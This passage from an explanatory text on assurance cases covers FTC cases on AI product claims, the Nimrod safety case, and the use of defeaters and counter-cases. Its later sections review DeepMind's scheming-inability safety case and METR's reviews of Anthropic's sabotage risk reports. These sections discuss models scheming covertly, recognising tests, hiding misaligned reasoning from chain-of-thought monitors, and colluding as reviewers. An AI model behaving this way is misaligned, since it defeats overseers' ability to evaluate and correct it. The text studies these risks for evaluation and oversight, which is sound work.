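In 2025 the FTC applied these rules to a claim about accessibility. The company accessiBe advertised its accessWidget plug-in as using AI to make any website comply with WCAG, the accessibility guidelines described earlier. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company claimed that one line of code would meet 30% of the requirements immediately and that an AI process would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. It also said the software would then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

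This claim is much easier to test than C2, because WCAG specifies what a website must do. It is also very strong. A site conforms at level AA, the level most accessibility policies use, only if it meets every relevant criterion at levels A and AA. One serious failure on one customer's site would therefore refute a claim about *any* website.

The FTC alleged many failures that it found by manually testing sites in industries from banking to medicine. On one site, a screen reader would have described pictures of filet mignon as "brown bread on white ceramic plate" or "gluten-free item". Elsewhere, people using a keyboard got stuck in a search box or couldn't change the month on a reservation form. The complaint doesn't give a failure rate or a method for choosing the sites, so these examples can't show how often the product failed. But it alleges that accessiBe's own testers found errors on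 nearly all the sites they tested by hand.

The complaint does not identify any test that the company relied on for its claim, but it describes what prospective customers saw, including demonstration videos, social media posts and apparently independent reviews. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had paid for some of these reviews, including a favourable article on the website Webdesigner Depot, for which it paid $1,900 and approved the text before publication. Even a sincere review would have been poor evidence if the reviewer could see the screen and use a mouse, because such a person might never encounter the barriers.

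The company's home page also advertised that more than 167,000 businesses trusted it. Many of the buyers were presumably website owners who had no expertise in accessibility and had reasons to want a quick and cheap solution, such as the risk of a lawsuit, which some of the advertising mentioned. Their trust is therefore less impressive than it would be if evidence were whatever its recipients accept.

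Affected users reached a different verdict much earlier. The National Federation of the Blind first objected publicly in July 2021, with a resolution about accessiBe's "disrespectful and misleading business practices", according to its *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission Regarding the accessiBe Consent Order* (2025). The FTC announced its proposed complaint about three and a half years later. This supports including affected users among those who judge whether reliance is reasonable, but it suggests that their objections may achieve little until someone with authority acts on them.

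The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and accessiBe neither admitted nor denied them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 April 2025 required the company to pay $1 million. It also barred claims about WCAG compliance or the product's performance unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity by the standards of the field, when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence.

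The last condition matters most for an assurance case, because a developer can't satisfy it by submitting one favourable study and leaving out three unfavourable ones. The order also requires accessiBe to keep, for five years after it last makes a claim, any tests, research or complaints that call that claim into question. An organisation buying the chatbot could put a similar duty in its contract and ask to see the contrary evidence before signing.

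One dispute was about the scope of the claim. Websites often send visitors to another company's site to book or pay, and accessWidget didn't fix those pages unless that site also used it. According to the complaint, accessiBe didn't disclose this adequately, and the order requires disclosure before a customer pays. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to say whether the law makes website owners responsible for such pages. He supported the deception charge because the alleged failures on customers' own sites were enough. But a claim that a disabled person can complete a purchase would fail if the payment page didn't work, whoever owned it.

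### The Workado case

Workado had a real test result for its AI Content Detector, but the test covered a different kind of text from what its advertising described. The company advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI system had written something. It also said that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material, and that it worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

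According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had created it for an undergraduate thesis and published it online as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing.

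The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Workado can't argue that better evidence for its claim was too expensive, because these results were already public and free. The 98.3% result was reasonable evidence that the model could recognise research abstracts written by ChatGPT, but anyone who read the other results could see that it didn't reasonably support a claim about advertising copy.

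The FTC's own account shows how easily a measured claim can change when it is restated. Its April 2025 press release gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%. In the complaint, that figure is the share of AI-generated texts that the model caught, not the share of all texts it classified correctly. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the results per 2,000 texts would be roughly as follows.

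| | Detector says "AI" | Detector says "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-generated texts | 532 | 468 |
| 1,000 human texts | 42 | 958 |

The detector would be right about 1,490 of the 2,000 texts, or 74.5%. The complaint compares its performance on AI-generated text to a coin toss, but a coin would wrongly flag about 500 of the human texts, while the detector would wrongly flag 42. On these assumptions, about 93% of the texts the detector flags are AI-generated, but so are a third of those it passes as human. An editor could therefore learn something from a flag but should put little trust in a pass. These results don't support the 98.3% figure, but a buyer would need the whole table to know what the detector is good for.

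Workado also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 requires evidence that is timely and sufficient in quality and quantity. The company must keep detailed records of any tests it relies on, including what it did to keep training data out of the test data, and any tables like the one above. It must also keep any documents explaining why the test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases". In an assurance case, that explanation would be the warrant.

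Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying the order already adequately addressed the alleged conduct. That is defensible for Workado, because the problem was that it ignored published results, not that anyone had falsified them. A buyer of a therapy chatbot has more reason to insist on an independent test, because the developer may hold the only data and a false claim could do much more harm.

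## Looking for reasons why the evidence might fail

Workado advertised a favourable test result although less favourable ones were already public. A developer can produce a one-sided case unintentionally, because people who set out to support a conclusion mostly collect material that supports it, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*. An assessor who checks only what is in the file is judging a biased selection, so assessors also need to look for evidence against the claim.

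### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care in this work would have prevented the loss. Those involved had instead assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

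Fuel probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The safety case covered fire in that part of the aircraft, but *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases, lists serious errors in what the case stated.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual situation |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
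| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

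The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected much of this. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the fleet's base helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The fleet had already lost at least three aircraft to other causes, one of them after a fire that the crew could not put out. British Aerospace did not fit the permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989, so earlier flights were not evidence of whether it was safe.

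Looking for doubts would not have been enough, because BAE Systems had already recorded many without resolving them. According to Haddon-Cave, it left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were. One of these hazards was H73, the risk of a fire from the duct. The ministry's team later rated it "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading the reports.

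Some engineers doubt that confirmation bias is the right diagnosis for safety cases in general. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list argues that the term originally applied more narrowly, to people who believe something, act on it, experience the world as if it were true, and become more convinced for that reason alone. The contributor sees nothing wrong with experiencing the world as if a safety case were true, since the developers were trying to make it true. But the Nimrod case seems to fit even the narrow definition, because years of flying reassured people despite frequent fuel leaks.

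### Three kinds of defeater

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. These are usually called rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters, respectively.

| Kind | Target | Chatbot example | What follows if the doubt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Screen-reader users cannot log in | C2 is false as worded, however good the ratings are |
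| Undermining | The evidence | The developer paid the people who rated the avatars | The ratings may be worthless, but the chatbot may still be accessible |
| Undercutting | The step | A friendly chatbot is not necessarily an accessible one | The ratings may be accurate, but they do not support C2 |

The kind of defeater affects what the developer should do. For example, better ratings might answer an undermining defeater, but they would not fix a problem with logging in.

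An assessor should also avoid concluding too much from a defeater. Showing that the developer paid the raters does not show that the chatbot is inaccessible. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark a claim as unsupported, rather than false, when an investigation confirms an ordinary defeater against it. They do the same for a parent claim when one of its subclaims is false, because the parent might still be true for another reason. But if the developer defines accessibility as meeting all four subclaims, C2 is false when any of them is false.

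### A procedure for testing each link

An assessor can start at the evidence and work up to the top claim. At each link, before looking at any results, the assessor writes down the strongest doubt and what observation would settle it. The doubt needs to be specific enough to check, such as "the developer paid people to choose Lisa" (an invented example) rather than "the study may be biased". The assessor then resolves the doubt, has the developer change the case or the system, or records the doubt that remains.

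| Link | Strongest doubt | Observation that would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the study to EC1 | The developer paid people to choose Lisa | Payment records and interviews with raters | Resolved: everyone received the same fee, whatever their vote |
| From EC1 to C2 | A friendly avatar does not improve access | Whether more people start a session when offered Lisa than when offered a plain avatar | Confirmed: the numbers are about equal, so the developer withdraws the ratings as support for C2 |
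| C2 itself | Screen-reader users cannot log in | Login attempts by screen-reader users on their own phones | Confirmed: the developer narrows C2 to exclude them until it repairs the login, and the organisation offers them another route to care |
| C2 itself | Network failures will interrupt sessions | A year of records from the bases | Still open: the organisation records the doubt and its risk, and provides a telephone line |

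Bloomfield and Rushby keep refuted defeaters in the case as commentary, so a later assessor with the same question can find the answer. A refutation can have its own defeaters. For example, payment records would not show a gift voucher, which is why the table includes interviews.

A doubt that the developer accepts without settling it is a *residual doubt*. Bloomfield and Rushby require the developer to show that its risk is below a threshold, taking into account the chance that the developer has misjudged it and the worst consequences if so. They have four categories of residual risk:

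- **Significant:** The risk is above the threshold by itself, so the developer must eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor:** The risk is below the threshold, but many such risks together might exceed it. Ten might be acceptable when 100 would not be.
- **Manageable:** A group of minor risks is small enough, in number and combined severity, to stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** Even many risks of this kind would not matter.

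Only negligible risks and manageable groups of minor risks are acceptable at the final assessment. Brief network failures might be acceptable if the telephone line works. A suspicion that commanders can read the transcripts would not be, because it could keep away many of the people the chatbot is meant to reach.

### Eliminative argumentation and counter-cases

Some developers build the whole case around doubts, using a method called *eliminative argumentation*. They start from the negative claim, such as "the chatbot is inaccessible", list every reason it might be true, and try to rule out each one. Francis Bacon proposed this way of establishing a scientific theory in 1620, and Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein adapted it for assurance. Engineers have used it for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams.

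The method makes doubts hard to ignore, but it depends on listing all of them. Even if a developer rules out problems with use, cost, reach and stigma, the chatbot might still be inaccessible because some service members do not speak its language well. A conventional case has the same weakness, since it also needs a sideclaim that its subclaims cover everything. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to build on a positive case and add negative arguments where they help.

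A *counter-case* is a full argument for the opposite conclusion, with its own claims, evidence and warrants. Its author has an easier task than the developer if C2 requires all four subclaims, because refuting one is enough. The author could concentrate on A1, which requires at least 90% of disabled users to finish a session without help. The evidence might be a trial in which far fewer did, and the warrant would be a reason to expect the same result from the version on sale. The author should also account for the developer's favourable evidence, for instance by noting that the friendliness survey reached only people who had already logged in.

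Reviewers have written counter-cases in practice. These are most useful when the reviewer did not work on the original case and gains nothing from its approval. But a skilled advocate can argue against almost anything, so a counter-case has to pass the same tests of relevance and sufficiency as the original. If the reviewer shows only that the developer's evidence is weak, C2 is unsupported but not shown to be false.

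Haddon-Cave recommended that the military call its safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the name would convey some of this scepticism. He had found that the people writing them argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be. The new name might remind them to look for those reasons, but it would not have made anyone read the reports on H73.

### Whether resolving a doubt raises confidence

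Assurance specialists disagree about what a developer gains by resolving a defeater. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views. On the deductive view, the argument is then as strong as it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the defeasible-reasoning view, the developer deserves extra credit for finding and resolving the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for checking the logic of a case follow the deductive view.

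For degrees of confidence, each view can be right, depending on what the assessor had already considered. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in C2, and 5 points of the remaining 20% are for the possibility that the login is broken. If a test shows that the login works, confidence rises to 80/95, or 84%. A second assessor is also 80% confident but has never thought about the login. When a colleague mentions it, this assessor gives it a 5% chance of being broken, and confidence falls to 76%. The same test then raises confidence to 76/95, which is 80% again.

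A search that finds no flaws can also raise confidence, by an amount that depends on how likely it was to find any that existed. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the evidence has no fatal flaw, and the search has a 70% chance of finding one if it exists. Finding none raises confidence to 93%. With only a 10% chance of finding such a flaw, confidence rises to just 82%. A developer should therefore get little credit for raising many weak doubts and refuting them all.

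### When to stop looking

There is no agreed rule for when to stop looking. Bloomfield and Rushby propose stopping when the case is *indefeasible*, meaning the people judging it are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This is a sensible goal, but it is hard to tell when a case has met it. The Nimrod team might have said that its case was indefeasible, because nobody there seriously expected to find a fatal flaw.

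One partial check is to have two people search separately and compare their lists. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults an inspection missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 serious doubts about the chatbot and another finds 10, with six on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's doubts, so the second list probably contains about half of all the doubts, for a total of about 20. The two reviewers found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four.

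This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. If both reviewers overlook the same hard-to-find doubts, the estimate will be too low. Two engineers from the same company might agree almost completely and still miss what a service member would notice. A large estimate of missing doubts is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is only weak support for stopping.

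How long to keep searching also depends on the stakes. An organisation might reasonably stop after two reviews if it plans a supervised pilot that it can end at any time, but continue if it intends to replace its therapists. It should decide when to stop before the search begins, because a team with a launch date is likely to feel that it has searched enough.

### Language models that propose defeaters

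Language models can write a long list of doubts in seconds. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on assurance cases for CERN's protection system and a small drone's battery. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples and no other information about the systems, and asked it to act as a safety analyst and find every defeater.

Human analysts had identified 123 defeaters across the two cases. Two of the researchers compared these with the model's answers, which fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17 (14%).

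The model had particular trouble spotting unstated assumptions. In one CERN claim, a controller responds to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts, but not the model, had questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might mislead the system. The model could also miss the main problem with the avatar ratings, which is an unstated assumption that friendliness improves access.

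When Gohar and colleagues asked the model for more doubts about the drone, it produced five reasonable ones that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference, such as bird attacks. The model also gave redundant and far-fetched answers, including one about budget constraints. They did not report what share of its proposals were useless, so their results do not show how much of an assessor's time it would waste.

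Experts also disagree about which proposals are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed 171 AI-generated defeaters from an earlier study of the CERN system and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was, and why it mattered, with 2 meaning a specific and reasonable answer.

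For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the experts gave the same score to 42 out of 75, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Across the two systems and three parts, agreement ranged from −0.024 to 0.442 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each expert gave the top "why" score to between 67% and 73% of the defeaters for each system, so they seem to have agreed that most explanations were reasonable, even though they didn't agree on which ones.

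Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. Its average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84. This result is less impressive because they trained the program on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, which were probably the easier ones. The program's scores also depend partly on how closely a defeater resembles the text of the assurance case, so it might give too low a score to a doubt about something the developer never mentioned.

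Rohlinger and colleagues also report Graydon's objection that work of this kind redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions instead of flaws in the reasoning. The drone study supports this objection, because all five of the new doubts are events that could drain the battery or prolong the flight, and none is a reason to distrust either the evidence or a step in the argument. Such a list may help with hazard analysis, but an assessor would still need to look for undermining and undercutting defeaters.

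Today's models would probably miss fewer of the known defeaters than GPT-3.5 did, but better models alone would not settle the experts' disagreements. An assessor can list doubts before reading the model's list, to avoid missing the same ones, and then ask the model for each of the three kinds of doubt separately. A person should still decide when a doubt is resolved. Reviewing a useless proposal takes a few minutes, but wrongly dismissing a good one could leave a fatal hazard in place.

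## What independent reviews of assurance cases have found

Practitioners use few of the techniques described so far. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, most often in the automotive, defence and aviation industries. The interviewees had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance.

| Method used to gain confidence in a case | Practitioners (of 19) |
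|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or an independent reader | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Systematic check of each step in the argument | 5 |
| Numerical method on a real system | 2 |

"Review" can mean very different things. The five participants who checked each step asked whether the lower claims supported the one above, and usually contrasted this with reviews that looked only at spelling, notation or style. One participant thought the field relied too much on peer review. A buyer therefore learns little from a note that somebody reviewed the case, unless the reviewer recorded which steps they examined and what they concluded.

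Reviewers who check each step of an argument can look for known kinds of mistake. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. They wrote it for safety professionals who may have no training in logic.

One participant's team had already produced a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first searched for defeaters, or reasons to doubt its argument, it found "something like 25 problems" that it had not seen before, and about 12 were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and nobody compared the result with what another ordinary review of the same length would have found. Still, the search took little effort compared with the consequences of releasing a product with 25 unnoticed problems.

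Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only one had a positive one. Of the 13, 11 knew of such methods but had never used one on a real system, and another had not heard of them before the interview. Of the two people who had used one, one liked it and the other gave no clear opinion. The interviews are therefore evidence that numerical methods have a bad reputation, not that they failed in use. The reputation may still be deserved, since participants doubted that the methods produce trustworthy results, and Graydon and Holloway's attempts to reproduce them support that doubt.

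Only six of the participants Diemert and colleagues recruited had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so these counts are not estimates for the whole industry.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes in detail how six outside reviewers judged the evidence for a frontier AI system. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

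The system was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. DeepMind argued that it could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It said that to do so under ordinary oversight, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that it lacked them.

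The reviewers put three questions to this evidence:

- **Proxy validity:** Do the tests reasonably represent the ability in question?
- **Benchmark performance:** Do the results robustly show that the model did badly on them?
- **Transfer:** How far do the results show that the model would lack the ability in deployment?

They used a five-point verbal scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

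| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability at the level that matters | Weak | Weak |

A scheming model would need both abilities, so DeepMind's argument needs only one of the two claims in the bottom row to be true. But the evidence for each claim was weak. The reviewers would expect a model without these abilities to fail the tests, but the failures had other plausible explanations. The model might have been bad at planning or using tools. It might also have been able to do more in deployment, where memory, tools and information from users could supply what it lacked in the test.

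The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided much evidence. A developer who reports "16 tests" should therefore explain how they overlap.

Two of the reviewers reached these ratings by applying confirmation theory, the basis of the relevance test described earlier. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they said the outputs "were not directly useful" and recommend the step only if time permits. This seems fair, because a rating of "weak confirmation" gives DeepMind little help in deciding what to fix. DeepMind can work out which test to build next from the reason for the rating, which is that the tests left out memory and repeated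 sessions.

### Attacking the theory behind the tests

Some of the reviewers' most important objections were not about test scores. DeepMind's argument assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The safety case cited "threat modelling and examples" to support this assumption, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees.

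They then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change, so the damage didn't require stealth.

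CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe financial harm. The reviewers set their own threshold because DeepMind's paper had not defined "severe harm". Both events refute the assumption as worded, but they were accidents, so they do not show how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. They suggest that a saboteur may need less than DeepMind assumed, since a harmful change could pass as an ordinary error.

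The top-level claim also covered many kinds of harm that the tests did not address. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be deliberate, but recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other kinds of harm.

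They also wrote three counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind relied too much on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation running it. None was meant to prove that severe harm would occur. If the counter-cases succeed, DeepMind's conclusion is unsupported but could still be true.

### How much the structured method added

Before the structured analysis, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

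An organisation with a small budget could therefore start by having several people spend a day reading the case separately. Readers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more problems at this stage, so the choice of readers matters. The readers had also studied the Assurance 2.0 method the week before, so their first impressions were those of trained readers.

The longer analysis produced arguments that DeepMind could check, including the counterexamples and the overlap between tests. But when the reviewers returned to their first lists of doubts at the end, they found a few significant ones that nobody had developed. For example, DeepMind assumed that a model either can scheme or cannot, but a model might be partly able to.

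Two facts affect how much weight the review's conclusions deserve. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had published it as research, but they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Robin Bloomfield, who co-developed Assurance 2.0, helped to design and write up the review, so its praise for the method is not independent. Neither fact weakens specific findings such as the overlap between the tests, which anyone can check against DeepMind's paper.

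### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has had much closer contact with a developer. It has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

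The table compares three reviews by METR: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research |
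| Access | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample data, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Non-public supplement, survey questions, material from the March review |
| What carried the conclusion | Anthropic's evidence, the models' limited abilities, experience with earlier models | Anthropic's evidence, plus weeks of public use without major incidents | METR's own tests, plus months of public use without credible reports of such automation |
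| Main disagreement | The model might hide misaligned reasoning and recognise tests | The alignment tests might miss misbehaviour | A staff survey could not establish that the risk was very low |
| Verdict on the conclusion | Agree | Agree | Agree, but the report's evidence is inadequate |

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in every review, but increasingly for reasons that were not part of Anthropic's argument. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report.

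In the March ratings, METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6. It was uncertain about the next claim, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. In the terms used earlier, the first is the measured claim and the second is the sideclaim needed to draw a conclusion from it. METR mainly worried that the model might recognise the tests. It also listed less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which made METR suspect that there was more.

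If Opus 4.6 could fully automate research in an important field, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so, so the lack of such reports is quite informative. The lack of major incidents is weaker evidence about sabotage, because covert sabotage might not cause a visible incident for a long time. Both kinds of evidence come from public use after Anthropic released the model, so neither could have justified the release.

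### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research was an internal survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. According to the report, none of them believed it met the threshold.

METR found several problems with this. One was that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. An employee who thought the probability was 30% would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" therefore cannot support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

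The answers had also changed. At first, three employees said that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up with only these five, nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that made the model seem weaker.

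One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees gave a probability below 50% and one did not answer.

METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only in later correspondence with Anthropic. External reviewers who rely on a developer's summary can repeat its errors, so for evidence this important they should ask for the individual responses, with names removed.

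The May review also shows a weakness in METR's rating scale. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. METR considered the report's evidence inadequate, but it rated none of the issues critical because evidence from outside the report had persuaded it that the conclusion was right. Someone who counted only critical issues would think the argument had passed. Separate ratings for whether the claim is true and whether the report's evidence establishes it would avoid this problem.

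### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic answered many of METR's criticisms by changing its reports or supplying more information. An earlier version of the October 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. In March 2026, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revisions.

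The most useful exchange began when METR asked Anthropic in 2025 to confirm a checklist of assumptions. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to keep suspicious reasoning out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers who had only the published report would have had little chance of discovering this.

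METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, who gave no sign of substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. On these points, the review depended on Anthropic's honesty and care.

The developer resolved some of METR's concerns with private answers. Such answers can make a review more accurate, but outsiders have to trust that the answers were good. A review of a corrected report also does not show what was wrong with the original. For the report on automated research, METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommended the one that covers the report as originally received. A buyer should ask for both versions, since the corrections show how reliable the developer's first draft was.

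Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both reviews in the first half of 2026. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor issue in March. Even an unused veto can matter, because readers may see only favourable reviews if a developer can block the others, and they cannot tell from a published review whether another was suppressed.

### Later reviews

Reviewers' access still varied widely in late 2026, even between reviews of the same document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto publication of the review.

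METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published sixteen days later, covers another part of the August report. This time Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any important finding depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both reviews could be described as "METR reviewed the August report", although only the second had this level of access.

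A reviewer can also begin with the risk instead of the developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an assessment is less likely to repeat the gaps in a developer's case, though it still needs the companies' cooperation.

### Language models as reviewers

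Developers now use language models to review evidence as well as to propose defeaters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The models being assessed are also Claude models.

Approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence. Claude might approve a sound assessment of well-aligned models, but it might also approve an assessment to protect models with hidden misaligned goals. Criticism is more useful because people can check a specific objection regardless of the model's motives for raising it.

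The same concern applies when one model checks material used to train or test another. In the March review, METR recommended using several different language models for important checks, ideally with people verifying their judgements. This would reduce the risk that one model misses something important or that models collude. Different models may still share blind spots, since developers train them on much of the same text.

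### Whether different assessors reach the same verdict

Nine of the 19 practitioners named subjectivity as a barrier to assessing confidence. One asked whom to trust if two assessors put "totally different numbers" into the same method.

The reviews of AI safety cases do not show how often two people would independently give the same verdict on the same step. The DeepMind reviewers published one joint rating for each claim, and METR did the same as an organisation. Two reviewers checked the logic of DeepMind's argument by taking separate branches and then criticising each other's work. This is a sensible way to find more problems, but it does not produce independent verdicts on the same step.

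Even a single team can be inconsistent in how it judges evidence. When weighing the evidence, the DeepMind reviewers treated two of the stealth tests as little evidence either way about the model's stealth. In one of their counter-cases, they described the same two tests as weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim. The difference is small, but the reviewers were judging the same results and had spent months on the case.

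A review team that reports only its joint verdict may also hide how much its members disagreed at first. In Diemert and colleagues' interview study, two analysts separately labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic. They agreed on an average of 57% of the detailed labels per passage before discussing their choices, and on 97% afterwards. Some of the increase probably came from correcting slips and clarifying definitions, and labelling a transcript is not the same as judging a safety case.

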